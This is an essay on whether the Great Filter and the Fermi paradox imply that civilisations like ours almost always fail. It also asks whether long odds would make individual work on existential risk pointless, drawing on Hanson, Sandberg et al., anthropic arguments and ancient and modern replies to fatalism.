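# Whether high odds of civilisational failure justify individual effort on existential risk

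## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Great Filter* (1998), started from the observation that nobody has found a sign of anyone settling or rebuilding a star, though the universe holds an enormous number of them, many much older than the Sun. Something stops the process almost everywhere. If it mostly stops civilisations that have come about as far as ours, almost every civilisation like ours fails, and we have no obvious reason to think ours is the exception.

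Some people spend their careers, or part of their income, on preventing that failure here. If nearly every civilisation in our position failed, presumably including many that tried hard not to, is it reasonable for one person to try? The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, has an entry on the Great Filter with two opposite answers. A filter that still lies ahead may call for more effort, since the danger is greater than it looked, or it may make effort a waste, since by assumption no civilisation so far has got past it. The entry adds that it would be surprising if learning that the filter lies ahead left the case for such effort exactly as strong as before.

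Hanson took the filter as a reason for more care. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if the filter is ahead of us, "we must relinquish all hope of ever colonizing the ...", a line that pessimists like to quote. But in the same essay he described the study of such dangers as extremely important and rather neglected, and he did not conclude that effort is pointless. Other people draw that conclusion from the claim that we will almost certainly fail, but the inference needs more premises than it seems to.

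### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom gives nearly the same definition, but says "Earth-originating intelligent life" where others say "humanity". His examples include nuclear war with far larger stockpiles than today's, an engineered superbug, an asteroid, a superintelligent machine with destructive goals, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that new surveillance technology protects from revolution. Such a regime might leave everybody alive, but it counts as an existential risk because it would never end.

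In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out another problem with defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Permanence matters just as much for disasters that humanity survives. A war that killed half the world's people and set industry back three centuries would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

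### Fermi's question

The puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, between the physicist Enrico Fermi and Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects letters from the three surviving guests. Konopinski remembered talk on the way there of flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed little green men for the city's missing rubbish bins. Jones dated the lunch to 1950 because the cartoon ran on 20 May that year. At the table Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they knew he meant extraterrestrials.

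In York's fuller recollection, Fermi went through the probabilities that a planet resembles Earth, that life starts on such a planet, that this life leads to something like humans, and that high technology arises and lasts. He concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He then suggested why they had not: flight between the stars might be impossible, nobody might ever think it worth the trouble, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it.

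Nobody published the stronger claim that extraterrestrials are not here and therefore do not exist for another 25 years. Robert Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), traces it to Michael Hart in 1975 and finds the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print only from 1977. Gray objects to both "Fermi" and "paradox". He thinks Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens, and that the argument contains no contradiction, only premises that may be false. His claim about Fermi is less certain than he suggests, because it relies on the closing remarks in York's letter, which York himself called hazy and advised Jones to discount. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, rightly points out that the problem is equally hard under any name.

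### A chain of hard steps

Hanson turned Fermi's question about aliens into a question about us. He listed the stages on what he took to be the likeliest path from dead matter to a civilisation nobody could miss:

1. a suitable star system, with organic compounds
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sex
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
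8. humanity's present stage
9. an "explosion" of colonisation

Hanson used "explosion" to mean descendants who spread outward at close to the speed of light, use most of the matter and energy within reach, and alter it in ways that astronomers elsewhere could see, for example by surrounding stars with energy collectors. He did not claim that his list of nine steps was complete, but *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still uses it to set out the problem, while describing the Great Filter as a speculative framework.

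The chances along such a path multiply, and a little algebra shows why it matters where the hard steps are. Write *e* for the chance that a given star system ever produces a civilisation at our stage, and *q* for the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly. The chance of the whole journey is *e* × *q*. Hanson counts a billion trillion stars (10²¹) in our past universe, and not one visible expansion among them, so *e* × *q* is unlikely to be much more than 10⁻²¹. But the empty sky limits only the product. Suppose that *e* is itself 10⁻²¹. Then we are probably the only civilisation ever to get this far, and *q* could be 90%. Now suppose that one star system in a billion reaches our stage. That makes a trillion civilisations, every one of which failed to expand, and *q* can hardly be much above one in a trillion. (Both values of *e* are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic.)

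If the filter is early, the hardest steps come before our stage of development, and humanity has already been very lucky to pass them. If it is late, they come after it. Discovering life elsewhere could therefore be a bad sign for humanity's future. Bostrom hopes that probes find Mars completely sterile. If life had started there independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could not be the hard step, and some of the improbability would have to lie in later steps, perhaps ones still ahead of us. Fossil bacteria would be a bad sign, and a vertebrate fossil would be far worse, because it would rule out almost every biological step as the hard one. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles how hard those steps were, so the division between *e* and *q* is an estimate.

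### Failure to expand is not extinction

This argument uses "failure" in an unusual sense, to mean that a civilisation never expands visibly, whatever else happens to it. This differs from dying out, since a civilisation could survive without ever expanding visibly, or die out after it had done so.

Hanson returned to this point in *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that killing all life on Earth is very hard, and that if a disaster killed most multicellular life, the survivors would still have about 1.5 billion years to evolve something as advanced as humans. On the filter's timescale that is only a delay, so human extinction, the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, need not count as a failure. On the other hand, a world government might forbid expansion for as long as life lasts, because it feared that distant colonists would escape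 its control and outgrow it. That would count as a failure even if nobody died. Hanson thinks neither kind of disaster is likely and worries about both to a similar degree.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also reviews several gentler possibilities. In Landis's model, colonisation spreads through the Galaxy as water percolates through porous rock, leaving large regions untouched. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilisations which grow too fast may collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or stay where they are. A sky that looks empty from Earth might then contain many old and healthy civilisations.

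| What happens | Does anyone expand visibly? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and no other technological species follows | No | Yes |
| Humanity dies out and a later species from Earth settles the stars | Yes, after a delay | Yes for humanity; arguably not on Bostrom's wording |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers within a few thousand years | Still possible | No |
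| A permanent world government forbids expansion | No | Yes, if most of humanity's potential goes with it |
| People live well around the Sun for a billion years and never leave | No | Depends on what one thinks humanity's potential includes |
| Machines destroy humanity and then spread through space | Yes | Yes |

The example of collapse and recovery in the table comes from Bostrom, who calls a thousand years "a sneeze" in this context. A civilisation on an older planet could have collapsed and recovered a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

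The chance of success that matters when choosing a career is *p*, the probability that a civilisation at our stage survives and lasts. The empty sky is direct evidence about *q*, the chance of visible expansion. If most civilisations last but stay at home, *q* can be tiny even when *p* is fairly high. Hanson argues that this should not reassure us, because *q* stays tiny only if practically none of a civilisation's descendants, over a million years, are ever both able and free to leave. It isn't enough for most of them to prefer a quiet life. He thinks even people who dislike the idea of colonising space should worry about a future that short or that unfree.

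### Odds, expected value and fatalism

The odds of success are the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure, *p*/(1−*p*), so a probability of 0.01 gives odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here about −4.6 with natural logarithms. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors, and doubling the odds always adds about 0.69. Doubling them from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99 raises the probability from 1% to about 2%, while doubling them from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 raises it from 50% to about 67%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post that applies the scale to extinction risk, describes it as stretching out the probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter more than subtraction suggests.

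Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A plan with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of ten lives saved. Someone who judges by expected value alone would consider this plan just as good as saving ten people for certain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* notes that in everyday speech the word means resignation towards events that seem inevitable, while philosophers usually use it for the view that nobody has the power to do anything other than what they actually do. Edward Craig's *Fatalism* (1998) also describes the sense that matters here, that the future will be as it will be whatever we think or do, though Craig finds this barely coherent on the face of it. For example, a fatalist about an illness thinks the patient has a 20% chance of recovery with or without a doctor,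 while a pessimist may think the chance is 2% without a doctor and 3% with one. The pessimist's forecast is much worse, but only the fatalist has a reason not to call one.

The Idle Argument, known to ancient philosophers, leads from one view to the other. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to, seeing a doctor won't help. So there is no point in going. Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, answered that your fate may be to recover *because* you see the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this answer as exactly right, but adds that it is not at all clear where a more general version of the argument goes wrong.

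### How likely, how changeable, how valuable

Most discussions of hopeless odds conflate three things: how likely success is, how much effort changes that likelihood, and how much success is worth. The first is the probability of success, *p*. The second is the marginal effect of effort, the amount by which one more unit of work changes *p*. If *V* is how much better success is than failure, the expected value of the extra work is the marginal effect times *V*. The claim that nearly all civilisations fail is only about *p*. Concluding from it that effort is useless requires a further claim about the marginal effect or *V*, and whether a small *p* implies a small marginal effect is debatable.

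The same *p* can go with very different prospects for individual effort. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* illustrates this with the chance that humanity flourishes, but the example works equally well for survival. Suppose you put the chance at 10%. You might mean that the outcome is still open and depends on what people do now. Or you might be about 90% sure that humanity is doomed and otherwise fairly sure that all will be well, in which case the 10% reflects your ignorance of an outcome that hardly anyone can change. Individual effort is much more likely to make a difference if the outcome is open.

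The value of success varies just as freely. Another Forethought essay, on better futures, gives the example of a chance of surviving this century above 80%, combined with a future less than a tenth as good as the best humanity could feasibly reach. In that case, most of what is at stake is how good the future will be if humanity survives. The quantities can also affect one another. David Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), argues that pessimism about risk tends to weaken rather than strengthen the case for reducing it. If the danger stays high century after century, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one.

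## How strong the evidence is that most civilisations fail

If each of *N* star systems has a chance *e* of producing a civilisation at our stage, and each such civilisation has a chance *q* of expanding visibly, the expected number of visible expansions is *N* × *e* × *q*. If that number were five, and each case were independent of the others, the chance of a completely empty sky would be below 1%. Since we see an empty sky, the expected number is probably not much more than one. This limits the product of *e* and *q*, but it doesn't show how much of the improbability comes from each.

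Hanson tried one way of dividing the filter in a 2010 blog post, *Beware Future Filters*. There are more than 10²⁰ old stars and no visible expansion, so the filter is at least 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) strong. If a tenth of it lies ahead of us, that is two orders of magnitude, and our chance of expanding is about 1%. This chance is very sensitive to the share ahead of us. It is 63% if the share is a hundredth and one in 100,000 if it is a quarter.

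If even a tenth of the filter lies ahead of us, 99 in 100 civilisations like ours never expand. Hanson offered that fraction as an illustration, not an estimate. He guessed that almost all of the filter is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, though he was "not willing to bet our future on that". He also pointed out that extrapolating from past wars and pandemics makes a disaster that kills everybody look very unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with a strong late filter.

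### The case for an early filter

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) is the most thorough attempt to work out where the improbability lies. It starts from the Drake equation, a 1961 formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per planetary system, the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears, and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. People usually use a single best guess for each factor.

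Multiplying best guesses can greatly understate the chance that a galaxy is empty, as a toy example shows. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together.

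Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the real equation. First they took other researchers' published estimates for each factor and recombined them at random. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they set their own ranges. Most were fairly narrow, but the range for the rate at which life begins had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much of a young planet's surface was suitable and because the odds of assembling a large molecule by chance fall exponentially with its size. With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The average is so high only because a minority of cases contain vast numbers of civilisations.

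These odds do not yet take into account our failure to observe other civilisations. Finding none around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%. If interstellar settlement is possible, the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises the 52% to 99.6%. The chance of being alone in the observable universe becomes 39% to 85%, depending on which observation one uses. If there is some probability that we would miss other civilisations however common they were, the figures move back towards their starting values in proportion to that probability.

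When the product of several uncertain factors turns out smaller than expected, we should mainly lower our estimate of whichever factor could most easily have been tiny. In this model, the observations cut the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but cut the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct, and that pessimism about humanity based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

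How convincing this is depends on the ranges used in the model. The model assumes that at least one intelligent species in 100 becomes detectable and that detectable civilisations last at least a century, which rules out a late filter of 15 or 20 orders of magnitude from the start. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would change if the chance of becoming detectable were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude.

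There is still a decent reason to treat the two sides differently. A chemical accident can easily have odds of one in 10⁵⁰, but a late filter has to stop practically every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics. If only 99% destroyed themselves, the sky would still be full of civilisations. The cosmologist Ken Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, lists many ways for a civilisation to stay small, including deciding not to grow, but finds it hard to imagine that all but one in a billion stay small.

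### Whether the past steps were hard

A separate argument for an early filter rests on timing. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's life of roughly ten billion. The pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection, so it would be odd if intelligent life typically needed about as long as a star lasts. If it typically needed much less, we should probably have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter therefore concluded that it typically needs far longer than a star lasts. On most planets it never has time to evolve, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth. In this hard-steps model, our evolution included several steps so improbable that each would usually take longer than the time available.

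Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute the hard-steps model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that the model has some support, since each of the five seems to have happened only once and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. But an event can seem to have happened only once without being improbable.

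A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages leaving no trace. Biologists long believed, for example, that a complex cell had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not have heard of them. Alternatively, the first lineage to take the step may have filled all the available space, or destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by how slowly the planet changed. In their account, complex cells and animals could not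 evolve until the environment could support them, and then they may have evolved quickly.

They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, only produced a testable alternative. If they are right, *e* is larger than Carter thought and something else has to explain the silence, which could be that most civilisations fail. But the possibility that intelligent life evolves easily is much weaker evidence for this than knowing that it does.

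Suppose that, before looking at the sky, you give even odds to a hard past and an easy one, and think that an easy past has a 1% chance of being followed by a late filter strong enough to keep the whole sky empty. A hard past makes an empty sky nearly certain, so seeing one should lead you to favour the hard past by about 100 to 1. If you raise the 1% to 10%, the hard past is still ahead by about 10 to 1. The work by Mills and colleagues should therefore worry mainly those who already found a near-perfect late filter plausible.

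### What finding life elsewhere would change

Hanson and Bostrom both argued that life elsewhere would be bad news for us. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They split *e* into the chance *r* that a planet develops simple life and the chance *s* that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours. They tried three priors, or sets of probabilities held before seeing any evidence. The first treats every value of *r*, *s* and *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second gives every order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the same weight. The third does the same but forces *r*, *s* and *q* to be equal, on the idea that conditions in a universe may generally favour complexity or generally hinder it.

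They reported the direction of each change and graphed its size. Applying their formulas to 10²² planets gives the following average values of *q*, which are in effect our chance of expanding.

| Prior | Before any evidence | After the silence | After also finding microbes on one planet | After also finding a civilisation like ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 50% | 4% | 2% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
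| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% | below 10⁻²¹ |
| The same, with *r*, *s* and *q* equal | 0.43% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Finding microbes would be moderately bad news on the first two priors. Our chance falls by half or by about a sixth, because the improbable step could still lie between microbes and people. Finding a second civilisation at our level would rule out that explanation, and our chance would collapse. On the third prior, finding life raises our chance a hundredfold, but only to two in 100 million. Verendel and Häggström present this as a counterexample to Hanson and Bostrom. In the second row, the silence makes almost no difference, so anyone who is pessimistic on that basis was already pessimistic before taking the silence into account.

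Verendel and Häggström think the third prior is too extreme to be a very good choice, and they call all conclusions of this kind highly tentative. There is too little independent evidence to justify any prior and too little data to outweigh whichever prior is chosen.

The two best-known possible signs of life elsewhere come from a rock on Mars and a distant planet. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover examined and sampled a rock in a dry riverbed, nicknamed Cheyava Falls. In September 2025 NASA announced that the sample contained potential biosignatures, which are features that might have a biological origin but need more study. The rock has organic molecules and a pattern of spots that on Earth comes mainly from microbes or from chemical reactions that could feed them. According to The Planetary Society's *A biosignature on Mars* (2025), the rover's scientists found no particularly strong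 evidence for any of the non-biological explanations, which is well short of ruling them out.

In April 2025, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, or a close relative of it, in James Webb Space Telescope data on K2-18 b, a planet about 120 light-years away (*New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*). On Earth, living things in the sea produce nearly all dimethyl sulfide. The three-sigma signal is suggestive but below the five sigma that physicists usually want for a discovery.

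Other groups soon disagreed. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), an analysis led by Rafael Luque, combined all the telescope's observations and found too little evidence for either gas. *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans* (Brown, 2026) describes two more reanalyses. Kevin Stevenson's group found a kind of noise in the data that made the result fragile, and Luis Welbanks's group found that many other molecules fitted the data about as well. New observations in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) showed only marginal signs of dimethyl sulfide, below about two sigma unless the planet has a strong haze.

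Even a firm detection of the gas would not prove that K2-18 b has life. Brown notes that astronomers have found the gas in a comet and in an interstellar cloud, where nothing lives. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) cites a calculation that life there would have to release about 20 times as much sulfur as life on Earth does for the gas to be detectable. In September 2026 Madhusudhan's group reported a survey of ten planets (abstract reproduced in Cowing 2026, *A Homogeneous Survey Of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra Of 10 Exoplanets*). The group found hints of complex molecules on K2-18 b and two similar planets but not on the other seven, and concluded that the signals probably come from real molecules rather than noise. They could not yet tell which molecules these were or whether life made them.

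Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth, and neither candidate should change anyone's estimate by much. Confirmed life on K2-18 b would matter more than confirmed life on Mars, because meteorites travel between Mars and Earth, and Martian microbes might therefore be related to us rather than a second origin of life. A confirmed second origin would also weaken the argument of Sandberg and colleagues. Most of the uncertainty about the past in their main model concerns how often life begins. Without it, the total would fall to roughly seven orders of magnitude, the level at which their conclusion can change. The rest concerns how simple life becomes intelligent, which they also regard as deeply uncertain.

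Failing to find life will reveal much less than finding it would. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculate that if a large space telescope examined about 60 suitable planets and found no life, we could be 95% confident that at most 5% of such planets have it. But the debate is over whether the fraction is closer to one in 100 or one in 10⁵⁰, and a survey of 60 planets can't distinguish between those.

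They also say that discovering many planets with large-scale, long-lasting technology would be cause for celebration. It would imply a low *q*, since it would suggest that civilisations are common and still fail to spread. But it would also show that civilisations often get through the dangerous stage and last, which would raise *p*, the chance of success that matters most here.

### Counting our own existence as evidence

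Verendel and Häggström deliberately left our own existence out of their calculation. They reasoned that whatever the true value of *e*, everyone who asks the question will find that their own planet produced them, so this fact favours no value over another. The self-indication assumption (SIA) contradicts this, because it holds that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten or 1,000 people are created, and all you know is that you are one of them. Under SIA, 1,000 people is a hundred times as likely as ten.

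In 2010 Katja Grace worked out what the self-indication assumption (SIA) implies for the Great Filter. The argument can be illustrated with three possible worlds, each with a million planets. An average of one civilisation expands in each world, so the absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't favour any of them, and they are equally probable before we apply SIA.

| World | Civilisations that reach our stage | Chance that each one expands | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
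|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | certain | 33.3% | 0.0001% |
| Filter split evenly | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| Late filter | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 33.3% | 99.9% |

Applying SIA cuts our chance of expanding from about one in three to about three in a million. SIA favours a late filter because a late filter lets many more civilisations get as far as ours. With realistic numbers of planets, the shift is far bigger. Grace calculated that someone who initially saw only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lay ahead could end up fairly confident that it did. Hanson, who had relied on SIA to reject other doomsday arguments, wrote that he had now drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

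The obvious reply is to reject SIA, and there are good grounds for doing so. The best known is Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories left, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment. Grace's argument has the same form, and it would override any amount of ordinary evidence about how life began.

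Rejecting SIA may not remove the case for a late filter, though. Hanson reports that Grace's honours thesis examined the three main rules for reasoning about which observer one is, and that all three make a late filter more likely than it would otherwise seem.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu gives a different reply that accepts SIA and applies it to simulated observers too. Grace's argument relies on the assumption that observers who seem to be at our stage really are at our stage. But a civilisation that had spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of its own past, whose inhabitants would believe they lived in an early civilisation like ours. Xu supposes that such simulations would contain a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position as a universe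 full of civilisations that never expand. SIA would then favour the universe with expansion by a trillion to one. We would most probably be in a simulation run by descendants of a humanity that succeeded, and SIA would give us no strong reason to expect or rule out late filters outside the simulation.

Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA. They argue only that anyone who trusts it enough to accept Grace's conclusion should accept this stranger one too. I don't find that reassuring, since people in a simulation have no guarantee of a long future. But it makes SIA a poor basis for confidence that civilisations like ours fail.

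### Universal doomsday

People who reject SIA face a different argument. According to the classic doomsday argument, if humanity were going to spread through the galaxy, almost all humans would live late in its history, and we would be unlikely to be among the first. We should therefore expect humanity's history to be short. The argument is weaker if there are many civilisations, because each has early members whether or not it lasts, so our being early is no special evidence about our own civilisation. It may still be evidence that few civilisations last, because if long-lived ones were common, nearly everybody would live late in one of them, and we do not. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin called this "universal doomsday" in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006).

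In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) calculated how strongly our early position suggests that most civilisations fail. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that become long-lived, and let *R* be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The chance that a randomly chosen person is as early as we are is 1/(1 + *f*(*R* − 1)). If *R* is a million, this chance is about two in a million when half of all civilisations are long-lived, and about one in two when only one in a million is. Our early position is therefore evidence for low values of *f*.

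The size of this effect again depends on the prior. If every value of *f* is equally likely beforehand, our chance of lasting falls from 50% to about 1/ln *R*, which is 7% when *R* is a million and 5% when it is a billion. The classic argument would reduce the same 50% to one in a million. Additional threats lower the chance further, to about 1% under the formula if there are two independent threats and every survival rate is equally likely for each.

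Gerig and colleagues also treated the number of threats as uncertain and assumed that half of all civilisations survive each one. One bell-shaped prior gave a 2% chance of lasting, and doubling its width cut that to two in a million. A prior with a longer tail, which put more weight on very large numbers of threats, gave four in a million. Under this argument, even a small suspicion that civilisations very rarely last can greatly reduce the chance that ours will. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that only one in a billion civilisations lasts can have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of belonging to one that does.

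The calculation assumes that SIA is false, because SIA would cancel the effect exactly. The three physicists disagree about whether SIA is false. The calculation also assumes that we can treat ourselves as random draws from everyone who ever lives, including people far in the future. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012), Gerig had earlier objected to the way Knobe and colleagues revised their estimate of the fraction directly, and preferred to revise one's confidence in different theories about it. Under his approach, if the only theories considered are that all civilisations last or that none do, the classic argument applies in full. Still, Gerig and colleagues thought it wise to spend considerable resources on averting known threats and settling space, since civilisations that do so are more likely to be among the few that last.

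### The range of defensible chances

If a reader finds Sandberg and colleagues convincing and gives no weight to arguments from counting observers, the absence of visible alien civilisations should change their estimate of our chance of avoiding failure very little. That estimate then depends on direct study of the dangers, and could be well above one half. Hanson's example, the first of Verendel and Häggström's priors, and universal doomsday with one or two threats all give a chance between 1% and 7%. More pessimistic priors reduce it to a few in a million, and SIA without simulations can reduce it further.

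These estimates do not deserve equal trust, but a reader who is unsure which argument is right can average them, weighting each by how likely its argument is to be sound. The average then depends mostly on the optimistic estimates. Someone who gives the early-filter view only a 20% chance of being right, and puts our chance of visible expansion at 50% if it is, should put the overall chance at 10% or more, even if the other views give us no chance. To get below 1%, they would have to give the early-filter view less than a 2% chance of being right, and the evidence does not justify that much confidence that it is wrong. An overall chance of visible expansion anywhere from about 5% to somewhat above 50% is easy to defend. The chance *p* that we survive and last could be higher, because a civilisation can last without expanding.

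## Whether a small chance of success makes effort useless

Written out in full, the argument that long odds make effort pointless looks like this:

1. Nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails.
2. We have no reason to think that ours is luckier than the rest.
3. So we will almost certainly fail.
4. So we will fail whatever we do.
5. Work that cannot change the outcome is pointless.
6. So work on existential risk is pointless.

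The evidence for premise 1 is weaker than it looks, but even if the premise is true, the argument fails because step 4 does not follow from step 3. Premise 2 is reasonable for anyone who has no special information about humanity, and together with premise 1 it implies step 3. Premise 5 is hard to dispute if the outcome is all that matters.

People who talk about hopeless odds tend to treat three different claims as one. The invented numbers in this table show how the claims differ.

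| Claim | Chance of success if nobody tries | Chance of success if many people try |
|---|---|---|
| We will probably fail | 1% | 3% |
| We will fail whatever we do | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing we do changes the chance | 30% | 30% |

Effort is pointless if we will fail whatever we do, or if nothing we do changes our chance of success. The first claim implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first, since a chance that nobody can change might still be a good one, like the chance that a tossed coin lands heads. "We will probably fail" implies neither claim, and it is the only one of the three that a count of failed civilisations directly supports.

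### The Idle Argument

The mistake in step 4 is at least as old as the Idle Argument, in which a patient reasons that a doctor is useless because fate has already settled whether the illness will pass. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains that the argument got its name because anyone it persuaded might sink into idleness. Much of what we know about the ancient debate comes from Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC). Cicero points out that the argument doesn't require fate, because the patient can reason the same way if it has always been true that they will recover.

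Chrysippus replied by dividing events into two kinds. Some are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Others require something else to happen too. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it would be absurd to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Chrysippus called such things fated together, and he thought that calling the doctor and getting well could be too. He still believed firmly in fate. Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany, records that he defined it as an eternal and unalterable series of circumstances, but held that we control our plans and decisions.

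Whether those two beliefs are compatible is a separate dispute. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the Idle Argument as a good objection to the Stoics' belief that everything is determined. People who work on existential risk don't have to settle that dispute, because they only need the outcome to depend on what people do.

Most of the commonly listed existential risks depend on what people do. A nuclear war requires someone to launch the missiles, and an engineered plague requires someone to make it. Chrysippus would have compared these disasters to the birth of Oedipus, which depended on his father sleeping with a woman. He contrasted such events with "simple" ones, such as the death of Socrates, which would happen whatever anyone did. A nearby exploding star would be closer to a simple event because people could not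 prevent it, though they might be able to prepare for it.

### Dummett's air raid

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, describes a version of the argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. As you set off for the shelter during an air raid, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you tonight or it isn't. If it is, your precautions won't work, and if it isn't, you don't need them.

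Some philosophers reject the fatalist's first step because they think statements about the future are not yet true or false. Dummett doubts that this helps, because the fatalist can say instead that "you will be killed in this raid" will become either true or false, and continue the argument as before.

Dummett finds the fallacy in the half of the argument where you survive. The fatalist goes from "you will not be killed" to "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed", and from there to "your precautions will make no difference". Dummett accepts the first step, on a weak reading of "if" that makes any such sentence true as long as you survive. But on that reading, "if you take no precautions, you *will* be killed" may also be true, because the two sentences conflict only if you take no precautions, and you are going to the shelter. So the fatalist's sentence is no evidence that you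 would have survived without going to the shelter, and the second step fails.

The sentence can also be read in a stronger, more ordinary way, as a claim about what would happen if you stayed in bed. The second move then works, but the first fails, because the shelter may be what saves you. The argument seems to work only because "if" changes its meaning halfway through.

A pessimist about civilisation may care more about the other half, where the bomb kills you. Dummett accepts that your precautions will then have been ineffective. Later in the paper, he says you can't consistently predict that something will not happen and believe that you can bring it about. A person who is certain that humanity will fail therefore has no reason to make an effort.

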